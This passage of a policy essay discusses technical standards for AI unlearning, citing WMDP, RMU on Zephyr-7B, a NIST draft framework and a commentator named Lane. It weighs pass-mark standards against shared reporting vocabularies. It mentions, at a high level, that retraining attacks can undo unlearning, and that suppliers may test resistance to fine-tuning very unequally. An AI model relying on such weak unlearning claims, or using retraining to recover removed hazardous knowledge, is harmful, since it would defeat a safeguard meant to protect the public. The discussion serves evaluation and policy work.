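Suppose a committee had written a standard in the spring of 2024, when the WMDP benchmark was new, and required models to score within ten percentage points of random guessing on it. Zephyr-7B would have passed on both biosecurity and cybersecurity after unlearning with RMU. Retraining attacks undid much of RMU's effect later that year, but the standard would have remained in force, and agencies might have relied on it to release weights. Researchers can challenge a test from a paper in their next paper, but a purchasing officer has little reason to question a test that a standards body has approved.

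Lane notes that governments can also use technical standards as barriers to trade. Under an early standard, a government could require foreign developers to prove, by a test that nobody can pass reliably, that their models lack certain knowledge. It could then decide for itself which failures to excuse.

Waiting also causes problems, because agencies and developers will make these decisions anyway. Lane observes that AI standards often arrive after companies have deployed the technology. Until then, each organization sets its own criteria. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), an August draft, offers organizations a method for designing assessments around their own objectives. This flexibility suits the wide variety of AI uses, but it does not help a buyer compare two suppliers who both say that they have removed a secret from their networks. One supplier may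 have tested its network by retraining it on a few hundred short texts, and the other may have spent a million dollars on the attack, yet both could truthfully report that the network resisted fine-tuning. A large weapons laboratory could find the difference by reading the test records, but a small agency might not know what to ask for.

The case against an early standard is strongest for a pass mark, which needs tests of known sensitivity. It is much weaker for a shared vocabulary and a fixed form for reporting tests, which would let buyers see the difference between those two suppliers. Lane allows that where the science is not ready for a consensus standard, the benefit may come from bringing people closer to agreeing on a later one. A standard limited to vocabulary and reporting would still carry a smaller version of the same risk, since a company could advertise that it had followed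 the reporting rules and let customers assume that the knowledge was gone.
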